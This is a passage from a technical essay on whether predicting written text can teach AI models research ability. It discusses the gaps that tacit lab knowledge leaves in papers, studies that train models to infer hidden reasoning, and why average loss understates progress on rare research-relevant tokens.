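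Software has the fullest public record. Version-control systems store the code before and after each saved change, along with a short note about the change's purpose, such as "fix crash when the file is empty". Issue trackers hold the reports of the bug and the arguments about its cause. From this material, a predictor can learn how people diagnose a fault as well as what the repaired program looks like. Attempts that a programmer deletes before saving leave no trace, but a reader can run both versions of the saved code to see what the change did.

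In laboratory science, the equivalent is the notebook, which usually stays in the laboratory even though it can contain exactly what a reader needs. Collins reports that Checkhov left a piece of Russian sapphire in Glasgow, where the team spent three weeks trying 20 ways of hanging it without getting a high Q. Checkhov then looked in the Moscow notebooks and found that this piece had never been as good as he had told the team.

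Referee reports record how scientists judge evidence, and some journals publish them. Errington and colleagues describe reviewers who approved a plan to repeat a cancer experiment with different cell lines. When the replication found no significant effect, reviewers suggested that the change in cell lines might be the reason. That might have been right, but nobody had thought the difference important before seeing the result. A model that learned to predict such reports would learn both about experimental design and about how people defend a finding they already believe.

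*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests AI agents using private laboratory records. Each of its 20 tasks gives an agent the records that existed when a laboratory in drug discovery or genomics had to decide what to do next. Graders compare the agent's plan with the laboratory's decision. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, each meeting about 41% of the criteria. Across all five agents, the success rate was 47% on criteria that required identifying what something was, but 21% on those that required choosing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

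In one task, a compound had triggered an unusually strong early signal in cells that later died, but no experiment had tested whether the signal caused the deaths. Four of the five agents designed the right test and then ranked it second. We would expect roughly this from Medawar's complaint, since papers describe the experiments people ran and rarely the options they rejected.

The agents also probably failed to apply some knowledge they already had. The company, Gamow Labs, then gave GPT-6 Astra one-sentence hints on five decisions that every agent had got wrong, and the model got all five right. For the dying cells, the hint was to put first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander. Any textbook on experimental design contains that principle, so the model probably knew it before the hint. The evidence is thin, because each hinted task ran only once and a good hint removes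 much of the difficulty. The test also assumes that the laboratory chose correctly, which may not be true. Gamow Labs offers to produce data of this kind for AI developers.

### Beginners with a written guide

Collins's laser builders were professional physicists, and they still needed more than the literature. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested people with almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in 2025, 153 volunteers attempted a series of biology tasks without a teacher or a protocol. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading language models of the time. The main outcome was completing three linked tasks, beginning with growing human cells. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without.

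The results for the separate tasks complicate this apparently strong support for the importance of tacit knowledge. Growing cells requires sterile technique and the ability to judge by eye whether cells are healthy, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. The researchers expected beginners to find it hard, but 55% of the internet-only group and 69% of the group with language models succeeded. The difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance. However, participants learned from video as well as text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, and a video can show what Collins would class as ostensive knowledge.

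Beginners gain more from language models when the task involves no manual work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to the models raised beginners' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. A natural explanation is that the models could supply the knowledge, but the beginners in the laboratory lacked the manual skill.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis of the laboratory trial, shows that this conclusion is too simple. It examined a task in which volunteers had to choose materials and then assemble DNA. According to the original coding, 56 people in the language-model group had requested the right materials, but only 12 (21%) completed the task, which suggests that most failed at the bench. But many of the 56 had requested several alternatives, and their notebooks showed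 that they then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41%.

The language models had often given wrong advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. So part of what had looked like missing manual skill was an error about facts available in writing. Nobody could have seen this from the requests for materials alone.

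Some researchers are trying to record the physical part of research. *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (2025) describes a headset for people who make tiny devices in a cleanroom. The system tracks what the wearer does, displays guidance and warnings, and generates a timeline of the experiment. Such recordings could capture some of the details that Checkhov had to demonstrate in person.

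Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that scientists use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory. Gaps in the written record may be one reason. Another is that cells take time to grow, even when the procedure is well documented.

### Inferring a step that nobody mentions

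A predictor can learn about an unwritten step if the step affects something that people do write. Suppose half of all laboratories have a good technique for measuring sapphire, half have a poor one, and none describes its technique. Laboratories with the good technique report a high Q in 90% of their papers, and the others in 10%. A predictor that has read nothing by a particular laboratory can do no better than assign a 50% chance that its next paper reports a high Q, which gives an expected loss of 1 bit.

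Now suppose the laboratory reports a high Q. The probability that it has the good technique rises to 90%. The probability that its next paper will also report a high Q is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

and the expected loss on that outcome falls to 0.68 bits. To make this improvement, a predictor has to keep track of which laboratories are good at the measurement, although no paper mentions the technique.

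The model would still have no description of the technique, but in some cases it could infer it from other published knowledge. Anyone who understood the TEA laser knew that the pulse had to be short, and textbooks on electricity explain that a capacitor discharges more slowly through a circuit with more inductance. If the resistance is low, quadrupling the inductance doubles the discharge time. A reader combining these facts could have predicted that the capacitor needed to be close to the electrode. Experiments that train language models to fill in missing reasoning test whether they can learn to make inferences like this.

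Some information about missing studies can also be recovered. Null results make up 9% of the published studies, but someone who knows how often researchers publish null, mixed and strong results can work out that they made up 22% of all the studies conducted. This doesn't reveal which hypotheses failed in the 31 null studies that nobody wrote up, so another team may spend money testing the same hypotheses.

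Other details are impossible to infer, however intelligent the reader. For example, knowing physics wouldn't reveal that Fred's skin was greasier than George's. Perfect prediction requires this information only if it affects what somebody writes, so a perfect predictor might not be able to give a newcomer exact instructions for hanging the crystal. It could suggest likely reasons for a low Q, such as friction at the clamp or too little grease. The newcomer would then have to test them one at a time, as the Moscow physicists did when they compared different threads.

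## Experiments on recovering unwritten reasoning from finished text

The sapphire example is a simple case of inference about a hidden variable. Let x be a finished text and let z be the process that led to it, including what the author tried, noticed and threw away. Readers see x but not z. To get the probability of the text, we add up the contributions of all the processes that could have led to it:

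p(x) = Σ_z p(z) p(x | z)

Here p(z) is the probability of a process z, and p(x | z) is the probability that z produces the text x. Inferring z can lower a model's loss, as it did for sapphire. But if two processes are equally likely to produce the same text, the text can't show which one happened.

### Two histories of one abstract

Suppose that 70% of the teams that discover a new blood-pressure drug predict its effect from its chemistry and then test it. The other 30% are testing the drug as a painkiller, notice that blood pressure has fallen, and find the chemical explanation afterwards. Both kinds of team write an abstract that gives the chemistry first and the result second. If each history leads to exactly this abstract with a probability of 1 in 1,000, then

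p(x) = 0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.001

and the probability that the team predicted the effect is 0.0007 / 0.001, or 70%. That was the probability before anyone read the abstract.

Other parts of the paper may contain a clue. If half of the accidental discoverers mention a pain test in their methods, but only 5% of the others do, a mention of the test raises the probability that the discovery was accidental from 30% to 81%. If the teams always delete the pain test, and no later text depends on the history, a predictor that assumed every discovery was planned would have the same loss as one that allowed for accidents, so z is not identifiable. Even a perfect predictor could therefore contain a wrong account of how people find drugs, and someone who used it to plan research might rely too heavily on chemistry.

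*Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this problem in astronomy. AI agents tried to reproduce a 2022 paper by Rix and colleagues from its text and public data. Rix and colleagues had found that a group of old stars around the centre of the Milky Way has a spread of about 2.7 kiloparsecs, or almost 9,000 light years. The text left three choices open: which stars to count, whether to leave out the region near the plane of the galaxy, and whether to correct a small systematic error in the telescope's measurements. The first choice had three options and the others had two each, so the agents ran all twelve possible analyses. They got spreads between 2.16 and 3.53 kiloparsecs, and only one analysis gave about 2.70.

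That match is good evidence against the other eleven analyses, but one outside the twelve might also give 2.7. The agents also never reproduced the paper's sample, because the stated selection gave them nearly 30,000 stars and the original analysis used 18,000 to 20,000. Eleven of thirteen further astronomy papers, all from *Nature*, left open at least one choice that a reader would have to make to reach the published number.

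The 2022 paper included the size of the telescope correction. The agents had read the paper, but they didn't realise that the correction mattered for this calculation until they saw how much it changed the results. A better reader could have realised this from the text the agents already had.

### When the text is a sufficient statistic

A sufficient statistic is a summary that keeps everything the full data could reveal about a question. Corielli (2026), in *Formalizing the Sufficiency Gap*, argues that next-token prediction is a reliable guide only when the preceding text is at least approximately sufficient, so that learning the writer's circumstances would change the next-token probabilities little or not at all.

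Corielli illustrates the failure with strings of 0s and 1s from two sources. One source always alternates, and the other tosses a fair coin, which sometimes alternates by chance. Suppose that after 010101 an ideal predictor gives the alternating source a probability of 90%. The probability it gives to the pattern continuing at the next digit is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.95, and the entropy of its prediction is 0.29 bits. If the digits come from the coin, the true entropy is 1 bit. Corielli calls the 0.71-bit difference the sufficiency gap. More training can't remove it, because the predictor is already ideal.

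The predictor's confidence in this case is justified on average, since nine out of ten such strings come from the alternating source, although Corielli describes it as "false authority". A person who saw only the digits could do no better, so the example shows a limit on what anyone can learn from the text.

Sufficiency is also too strict a requirement if we only want useful predictions. The sapphire predictor's forecasts improved even though it never identified a laboratory's technique with certainty.

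Evidence from outside the text can help identify its source. Suppose a test identifies the source correctly 80% of the time, and it points to the coin. The probability of the alternating source falls from 90% to 69%, so it is still the better guess. If the test is right 95% of the time, the probability falls to 32%. In general, the test changes which source is more likely only if its accuracy is greater than the probability of the wrong source based on the text alone. In research, experiments provide this kind of evidence. Corielli adds that the model must have learned how to treat such a signal as evidence.

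There is some evidence that predictors infer hidden variables when the text allows it. *I Predict Therefore I Am* proves that, under mild conditions, a next-token predictor's internal representations approximate the log probabilities of the hidden concepts behind a text, even when the text doesn't settle which concepts those are. In *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, a transformer learned artificial systems of causes and effects, far simpler than a laboratory, from text about them. It could then answer questions about what would have happened under other conditions, even for systems where its training text contained no questions of that kind.

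### Teaching a model to think between the words

Several groups have tried to train models to write out the reasoning that a text omits. An early example is by Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024), in *Quiet-STaR*. They started from Mistral 7B, an open base model with 7 billion parameters, and web pages rich in mathematics. The training loop has four steps:

1. After each token of the page, the model writes several short "thoughts".
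2. It predicts the next few tokens with and without each thought, and a small extra network decides how much weight the thought should get.
3. A thought earns a reward if it makes the real next tokens more probable than the average thought at the same place does.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the rewarded thoughts more likely in future.

Without any training on test questions, accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and from 36.3% to 47.2% on common-sense questions. Training on general web pages instead gave scores of 8.1% and 42.6%. Prediction improved on difficult tokens, such as the name of a theorem or the start of the next step in a proof, but barely improved on the average token.

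Some of the thoughts were plainly not what the writer had been thinking. On one web page, the writer explains that the first half of a certain kind of proof tends to be the "trickiest for students". Just before those words, the model generated the thought "in some sense - to be the more difficult". This usefully paraphrases what comes next but contains nothing about how the writer knew which half students find hard. Zelikman and colleagues also point out that, in principle, generating thoughts would not improve a language model that already predicts optimally.

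### Treating a text as compressed thought

Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, used the hidden-process formula directly. They describe finished writing, such as a research paper, as a compressed record of its author's thinking, and they tried to recover that thinking. They had GPT-4o-mini read each passage of a mathematical web page, along with the text before it, and write down the background knowledge and reasoning that might lie behind the passage. They then trained a much smaller model, with 1.1 billion parameters, on the passages together with these inferred thoughts. Some training examples put the thoughts before the passage, which taught the model to use reasoning to predict text, and others put them after, which taught it to infer reasoning from text.

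The pages contained 480 million tokens, and every version of the experiment used 8 billion training tokens in total, with repeats where necessary. MATH is a set of competition problems.

| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The same pages, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| 8 billion tokens of different pages | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini's rewrites of the pages, with reasoning steps | 19.4% | 21.1% |
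| Thoughts mixed with unrelated passages | 22.4% | 20.2% |
| Thoughts next to the passages they explain | 25.4% | 33.6% |

On MATH, most of the gain over repeating the pages came from training on GPT-4o-mini's reasoning, whether or not it explained the neighbouring passage. Matching the reasoning to the passage mattered much more on GSM8K.

Ruan and colleagues next had the small model write its own thoughts, after a start on 240 million tokens with thoughts from GPT-4o-mini. For each new passage x it wrote four candidate thoughts. The researchers gave each thought z the weight

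p(z, x) / q(z | x)

where p(z, x) is the model's probability for the thought followed by the passage, and q(z | x) is its probability of writing that thought after seeing the passage. They picked one candidate at random in proportion to these weights, retrained the model on the chosen thoughts, and repeated the process. Accuracy on MATH rose for three rounds. The weights favour simple thoughts that make the passage probable, and nothing in them measures whether the author had the same thought.

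Each thought also explains only one passage, so Ruan and colleagues call their method "myopic" and doubt that it can capture the planning behind a research paper or a novel.

### Reasoning about the next token

In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) turned next-token prediction into a reasoning problem with a checkable answer. They took 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions and picked out the tokens that were hard for a small model to predict. For each of these tokens, a 14-billion-parameter model already trained to reason at length wrote eight chains of reasoning, each ending in a guess. A guess received a reward of 1 if it exactly matched the start of the real continuation and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning then made the model more likely to produce the kind of reasoning that had led to correct guesses.

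On the hardest tokens, the original model guessed right 20.4% of the time without reasoning but only 1.4% with it. The trained model, using reasoning, guessed right 23.8% of the time. It also did better on other material, scoring 56.3% on a set of problems with checkable answers, compared with 51.2% for the original. When Dong and colleagues instead gave the original model further ordinary next-token training on the same solutions, its accuracy fell to 10.7%. Finished solutions might be poor material for teaching reasoning, but training on terse text may also just have stopped the model from reasoning at length.

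A published sample of the reasoning is about a page on calculating the length of a vector. It covers which words commonly follow "we can go over some", how educational pages usually continue, and whether the next token might be a space or a new heading. An editor might reason this way about a damaged manuscript, but the page's author didn't need to, because they already knew what the next section was about.

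The exact-match reward encourages such guesses about wording. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) describes a version where the model predicts a whole segment of text, including text from scientific preprints, and is rewarded for matching its meaning. In one method from *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026), a stronger model compares the original continuation with its own rewrite and the trained model's attempts, and rewards whichever is best. Judges preferred the resulting model's writing to that of an ordinarily trained one in up to 86.3% of comparisons. The method improves writing quality by no longer treating the human text as the right answer.

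Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, tested whether inserting reasoning into training documents lowers the loss on ordinary text. They report that Ruan and colleagues had not found this improvement on mathematical pages. Kim and colleagues split each web document into pieces and had an 8-billion-parameter model write a rationale for getting from the text before each split to the text after it. They then trained a 300-million-parameter model on both the original documents and the versions with rationales inserted.

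The stretched documents helped as much as having 1.80 times as many real documents. Rephrasing each document 32 times helped as much as having 1.48 times as many, and joining those rephrasings into one long document raised the figure to 1.64. Much of the benefit therefore didn't depend on reasoning. The model that wrote the rationales was also larger and had been trained on far more text than the model trained on them, so the rationales probably contained some of its extra knowledge as well as reasoning. Still, the stretched documents also reduced the loss on recent computer science papers, which are closer to research than school problems are.

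None of these experiments compared the generated thoughts with a record of what the author was thinking. This may not matter for a proof, because any valid derivation of the theorem is enough. It matters more for an experiment, because two explanations can fit the published result equally well but lead to different predictions about the next experiment.

### Trials on research papers

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to research in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, using 2,823 machine-learning papers from 2024. For each paper, a language model extracted the research question, in wording meant not to reveal the answer, and selected up to five earlier papers that had probably inspired the work. A strong reasoning model then wrote a proposal as it might have looked before the research began, along with the reasoning behind it, including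 what earlier work had left undone and which ideas were worth borrowing. The researchers trained smaller models to produce the reasoning and the proposal from the question and the earlier papers.

They tested the models on questions from 819 papers published in 2025. Another language model scored, out of 100, how closely each proposal matched the most similar paper from that year. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, scored 63.0 before training, 65.1 after training on proposals alone, and 69.7 after training on proposals with reasoning at each stage. For the two smaller models, the reasoning added only 1.2 points. Hypotheses and methods improved more than experimental plans, and one of the smaller models got worse at planning experiments.

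Graduate students who had reviewed for conferences compared 60 of the largest model's proposals with proposals derived from the published papers. Each side won 25 comparisons, and 10 were ties. The researchers also had a coding agent carry out two of the model's proposals, and both measurably improved on existing methods.

So reconstructed reasoning can help a model propose research, at least in a field where experiments run on a computer. It is much less clear whether the original researchers reasoned the same way. The model that reconstructed the reasoning was given the finished paper, and *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) warns that the explanation in a paper often consists of insights that came only after the results. A model trained on such explanations may learn to write plans that assume the results are already known.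 The score also measures agreement with what people went on to publish, so a good idea that nobody published would score poorly.

In *Reconstruction*, Chen, Fei and colleagues (2026) set a harder task by also withholding the question. They gave seven frontier models only the works that a paper cites and asked for the paper's central idea. Across 643 papers in six fields, single models produced a matching idea 3.4% to 15.0% of the time. When models reviewed each other's ideas and the best ideas went through a tournament, the rate rose to an average of 36.0%. The rate was 31.1% for papers that appeared after the models' training data ended, so memory of the papers can't explain most of the success.

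Even this task reveals part of the research process. Researchers often add references while they write, once they know what they have found, and a list that combines two unrelated subjects strongly suggests that the idea connects them. The team that came up with the idea had to pick those works out of everything it had read.

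## Whether research-relevant text shows up in average loss

Zelikman and colleagues trained a model to generate thoughts, which helped it predict the next step of a proof but barely changed its average loss. Research ability could be just as hard to detect from average loss. Most of the words in a paper on a blood-pressure drug would be the same whatever the researchers had found, and a model can predict them without knowing any pharmacology. If only a few words depend on the research, a model could become much better or worse at research while its average loss stayed almost the same.

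### One insight in 100,000 tokens

Suppose that one token in 100,000 depends on a research insight. Suppose also that a capable model predicts each of these tokens 3 nats better than an ordinary model does, which means giving it about 20 times the probability. If the two models are equally good at everything else, the capable model's average loss is lower by

3 / 100,000 = 0.00003 nats per token

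Both inputs are guesses, but the result would still be tiny if insights were ten times as common. By Pachocki's figures, GPT-4's loss is 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's, a difference thousands of times as large. On the curve that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, increasing Chinchilla from 70 billion parameters to 70.07 billion would also reduce the loss by about 0.00003. If one token in a hundred is a comma, a model could get the same reduction by raising the probability it gives to those commas from 0.5 to 0.5015.

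A difference this small is also hard to measure, because evaluators can test a model on only a sample of text. Suppose that the gap between two models' losses varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. On a sample of 10 million tokens, the gap between their averages then has a standard error of

0.5 / √10,000,000 = 0.00016 nats

This standard error is five times the effect. To reduce it to 0.00001 nats, an evaluator would need 2.5 billion tokens, and more in practice, because tokens from the same document are not independent. Even then, the evaluator couldn't tell whether the model had become better at predicting research-relevant text or punctuation.

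The same 10 million tokens contain about 100 that depend on an insight. An evaluator who knew which ones could measure the loss on those alone, and an advantage of 3 nats on each would be easy to see.

### Averaging over scientific papers

Measuring the loss on scientific papers alone would help show the difference between the models. If papers make up a fraction s of the whole collection's text and contain all the insights, the difference rises from 0.00003 to 0.00003 / s.

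Papers and abstracts from PubMed and arXiv make up roughly a quarter of The Pile, a training collection that the research group EleutherAI released in 2020. With that share, scientific text would contain one insight token in every 25,000 tokens, or about one for every four or five papers of typical length, and the difference on papers would be 0.00012 nats. If papers made up only 2% of the collection, the same overall rate would mean nearly three insight tokens per paper and a difference of 0.0015 nats. Leading developers do not publish the mix of text they train on today.

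Even in a paper full of insights, most of the loss comes from other things, such as the author's choice of words and the names in the citations. A lower loss on physics papers could mean that a model has become better at physics, or that it has learned how physicists format equations.

### The last fractions of a bit

A small reduction in loss can still matter a great deal. The writer Gwern Branwen (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, summed up this view as "The last bits are deepest". The essay describes what a model learns as its loss on English text falls:

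| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing |
| About 5 | How often each letter and space occurs |
| 3–4 | Spelling and punctuation |
| Just under 3 | Which words tend to occur near each other |
| About 2 | Enough grammar for sentences to start making sense |
| 1–2 | Enough to sound human for a few sentences |

The early gains are large because they apply to almost every character. Later gains apply to fewer and fewer. Gwern gives the example of "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that doesn't connect "Janelle" with "she" and guesses between "he" and "she" loses one bit. The sentence has 73 characters, so the mistake adds only 0.014 bits per character, although any reader would notice it. Forgetting that someone in the story died ten sentences earlier adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character,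 by Gwern's estimate.

Gwern also explains why training might eventually reach the deeper patterns. A network can probably memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need for a general method of addition, so memorising works better at first. But the internet contains far too many different sums to memorise, so with enough text, the most compact way to predict them is to learn to add.

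This explanation works well for addition, which comes up constantly. It is less convincing for research, because each discovery is new and may affect only a handful of tokens. The remaining reducible loss also includes many shallow details, such as the spelling of rare surnames and the layout of obscure websites. Gwern raised a similar doubt, that a model might spend all its training absorbing more facts and surface patterns without ever learning to reason. Gwern had once found the argument from prediction to ability logically sound but too much like a magic trick.

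GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind because it could learn new tasks from a few examples in the prompt, which GPT-2 could hardly do. Gwern estimated that GPT-3 had about half of GPT-2's loss, but this compares GPT-2's loss in bits (3.3) with GPT-3's in nats (1.73). In the same unit, the loss fell by only about a quarter, which strengthens the point that a modest fall in loss can accompany a large change in ability. Interconnects' *metaphors for what scaling may solve* similarly suggests that small reductions in loss could be disproportionately valuable.

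If Gwern is right, average loss becomes a worse guide to ability as models improve, because the same reduction in loss can bring a much larger gain in ability. Gwern knew of no one who could predict which abilities the next reduction would bring.

### Skills that a model learns late

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a mathematical version of a similar idea. They assume that predicting text requires a long list of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta, and that a model either has each one or doesn't. Some are useful far more often than others. If we rank them from the most common to the rarest, the skill at rank k helps with a share of tokens proportional to

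1 / k^(1 + α)

where α is a positive number. A model learns the common skills before the rare ones because they reduce the loss more. Once it has learned the first n skills, its remaining reducible loss is proportional to 1 / n^α. Each skill may appear suddenly, but the average over thousands of skills falls smoothly.

Michaud and colleagues first tested this on an artificial problem with 500 tasks. In each task, a small network received 100 binary digits and had to compute whether three of them, a different three for each task, contained an odd number of 1s. Some tasks came up much more often than others. The network's average loss fell smoothly, but its loss on each task stayed level and then dropped abruptly, usually earlier for more common tasks.

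They then measured the Pythia models, a family of open language models of different sizes, on about 10 million tokens from The Pile. The loss fell with model size as the formula predicts for α = 0.083. With that value, a model must learn 13% more skills to reduce its remaining reducible loss by 1%, and a skill that helps with one token in 100,000 ranks about 4,000th on the list.

The formula also gives a reason to take average loss seriously. With α at 0.083, skills rarer than one in 100,000 together account for nearly half of the loss that learning skills can remove. Learning one rare skill lowers the average too little to notice, but learning thousands of them lowers it noticeably. If research draws on thousands of rare skills, a large fall in average loss is some evidence that a model has acquired many of them, though it doesn't show which ones.

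The estimate that the rarer skills account for half is very sensitive to α. When Michaud and colleagues grouped tokens by the skill that a small model seemed to use for each, the group sizes suggested an α nearer 0.24, which was within their wide margin of error. With an α of 0.24, the rarer skills account for only about an eighth.

Learning may also be less orderly than the formula assumes. On most tokens, the Pythia models improved gradually over several sizes instead of making one jump. Michaud and colleagues suggest that many skills contribute to each of these tokens, but they acknowledge that models might not learn in separate pieces at all. They also treat skills as independent, although some probably depend on others. For example, a model can't spot a missing control group unless it already understands why experiments need one. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization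 model usually underestimates how fast the loss falls during training, so it may predict that rare skills appear later than they do.

The broader idea doesn't require separate skills. *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) also attributes the smooth fall in loss to patterns that become steadily rarer in the data, and argues that this is a fact about natural data more than about neural networks. Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting when a model will gain an ability by estimating how often that ability would help it predict its training text. Forecasting research ability this way would first require finding the tokens that depend on it.

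### Measuring the loss on selected tokens

A high loss isn't enough to identify research-relevant tokens. Michaud and colleagues found that losses close to zero were by far the most common, and that tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits contributed most of the average. Either an unexpected result or an arbitrary surname can have a loss that high.

In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) studied how the loss on each token changed during training. They further trained TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and tracked its loss on about 320,000 other tokens. The loss stayed low on 51% of these and high on 11%. It fell noticeably on 26%, and it rose on 12% even though the model's overall loss fell.

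They then tried training TinyLlama only on tokens that seemed worth learning. To choose these, they trained a reference model on half a billion tokens of high-quality mathematics. If the reference model predicted a token much better than TinyLlama did, the token was probably predictable but TinyLlama had yet to learn it. Training on the 60% of tokens with the largest gaps between the two models gave an average accuracy of 38.1% on nine sets of test problems, mostly in mathematics, compared with 21.6% for training on every token. Some of the gain may have come from the reference model's training text, which included material written by GPT models. But both versions of TinyLlama trained on the same web pages, so the choice of tokens made a large difference.

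Work on long documents shows more directly how an average can miss an ability. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025), perplexity, a measure of average loss, is a good predictor of scores on short tasks when measured on short texts, but the relationship is much weaker for long texts. In *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that LLaMA 2, which can handle only 4,096 tokens at a time, had about the same perplexity as models built to read much longer texts. This is possible because a model can predict most words from the few sentences before them.

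In one test from *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a model has to report the number stored on a particular line of a long document. Most of its answer repeats the wording of the question, and only the number requires finding the line. Perplexity on the number was closely related to accuracy, while perplexity on the other words was almost unrelated to it.

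Ordinary text has no marked answers, so Fang and colleagues used a strong model to find tokens that depend on distant text. They compared the probability the model gave each token with all the preceding text and with only a short stretch of it. In a collection of government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens became more than about seven times as probable with the full text. They kept these tokens, except those the model still predicted badly. Across several language models, perplexity on the kept tokens had a correlation of −0.96 with scores on a benchmark of long-document tasks. The correlation is negative because lower perplexity is better. Perplexity on all tokens had almost no correlation with the same scores.

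No method of selecting tokens works for every ability. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared several measures for judging different ways of writing out reasoning. With one small model, ordinary perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.82, while two versions of Fang and colleagues' measure had 0.60 and 0.62. The reasoning passages were short, so a method designed for long documents offered little benefit.

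How much a word matters can also be separate from how easy it is to predict. *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025) describes an experiment that stopped models from writing certain words while they solved mathematics problems. Blocking words that prompt a model to stop and reflect greatly reduced its accuracy, while blocking other words had little or no effect. Published papers rarely contain these reflective words, so a model's loss on papers would be a poor measure of how well it uses them.

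For research, *Rho-1* and Fang and colleagues' method share a more serious limitation: both use an existing model to select which tokens count. If that model can't predict a discovery even with the full text, the method will treat the discovery as noise. These methods can find tokens that depend on an insight the existing model already has, but they are likely to discard those that only a better researcher could predict.

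A person who knows the right answer can instead choose which tokens to measure. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) proposes comparing a model's perplexity on a correct text and an incorrect one, and calculating how much of the difference comes from the pivotal words. If a model's total loss is 4 bits lower on "The drug lowered blood pressure in mice" than on the same sentence with "raised", and 3 of those bits come from the verb, then the verb accounts for 75% of the difference. If most of the difference came from "mice", the model's preference for the true sentence would be poor evidence that it understood the drug.

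Some evidence also suggests that average loss becomes less informative as models grow. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) reports that only one component of the loss falls predictably with model size, and that this component makes up a smaller share of the loss in larger models. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that predicting task performance directly from data works better than using a fixed formula.

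### A wrong answer with almost no loss

A model can have a very low average loss on a text even though it gets the one important token wrong. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that this must happen in a simple copying task. A transformer reads a string of 0s and 1s and must copy it, always choosing the digit it assigns the highest probability. Suppose it can correctly and confidently copy a string of zeros of any length, and the last 0 is then changed to a 1. In most kinds of transformer in use, changing one digit affects the predictions less as the string gets longer. Once the string is long enough, the model still writes all zeros and gets the last digit wrong.

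Suppose the model gives each correct zero a probability of 0.999 and the final 1 a probability of 0.001. The loss on the final digit is 6.9 nats. Over 100 digits, the average loss is 0.07 nats per digit. Over 10,000 digits, it is 0.0017, which is hard to distinguish from the 0.0010 on the string that the model copies correctly. The same could happen with a long proof that contains one difficult step. When Veličković and colleagues tested a small transformer and Google's Gemma 3 4B, the difference between the two averages shrank as the strings got longer, though Gemma's results were noisy.

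Averaging is one problem. Another is that loss depends on confidence as well as accuracy, so a less accurate model can have a lower loss. Suppose one model answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.8. Its average loss is 0.50 nats. Another model answers 90% correctly but always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.999. Its average loss is higher, at 0.69 nats, because its loss on each mistake is 6.9 nats.

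Veličković and colleagues trained a transformer to say whether a string contained an odd number of 1s, and saved a copy every 100 steps. On strings of the lengths used in training, up to 16 digits, copies with lower loss were nearly always more accurate (a correlation of −0.94 between loss and accuracy). On strings of 128 digits, that relationship disappeared (+0.31), and the most accurate copy had one of the worst losses. Average loss on familiar kinds of text may therefore be a reasonable guide to familiar abilities. But research is more likely to resemble the long strings, since it involves questions that the model's training text didn't settle.

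### Why a perfect predictor cannot neglect rare tokens

The average reducible loss is a sum over every context c that can occur in the text:

average reducible loss = Σ_c P(c) × KL(c)

P(c) is how often the context occurs, and KL(c) is the extra loss there, which is never negative, so good predictions in one place can't cancel out bad ones elsewhere. If tokens that depend on research make up a fraction s of the text, the average extra loss on them is at most the total reducible loss divided by s. With s at one in 100,000, the limits are:

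| Reducible loss over all text (nats per token) | Most that the average extra loss on research tokens could be (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.25 (roughly Chinchilla's) | 25,000 |
| 0.00003 | 3 |
| 0.000001 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 |

A limit of 25,000 nats does not guarantee that a model can do research. Even a model within 0.00003 nats of perfection might lack the whole 3-nat advantage of the capable model in the earlier example. Barnett and Besiroglu's Direct Approach has this weakness because it infers ability from average loss. But a model with a reducible loss of exactly zero must predict even the rarest tokens as well as possible.

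Veličković and colleagues' proof is consistent with this. A model that chooses the wrong one of two digits has given the right digit a probability of at most one half, so its loss on that digit is at least 0.69 nats. Averaged over the whole string, that loss approaches zero as the string gets longer but never reaches it. A perfect predictor would get every digit right, so no transformer covered by the proof can perfectly predict copied strings of every length.

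## Tests of predicting research results before seeing them

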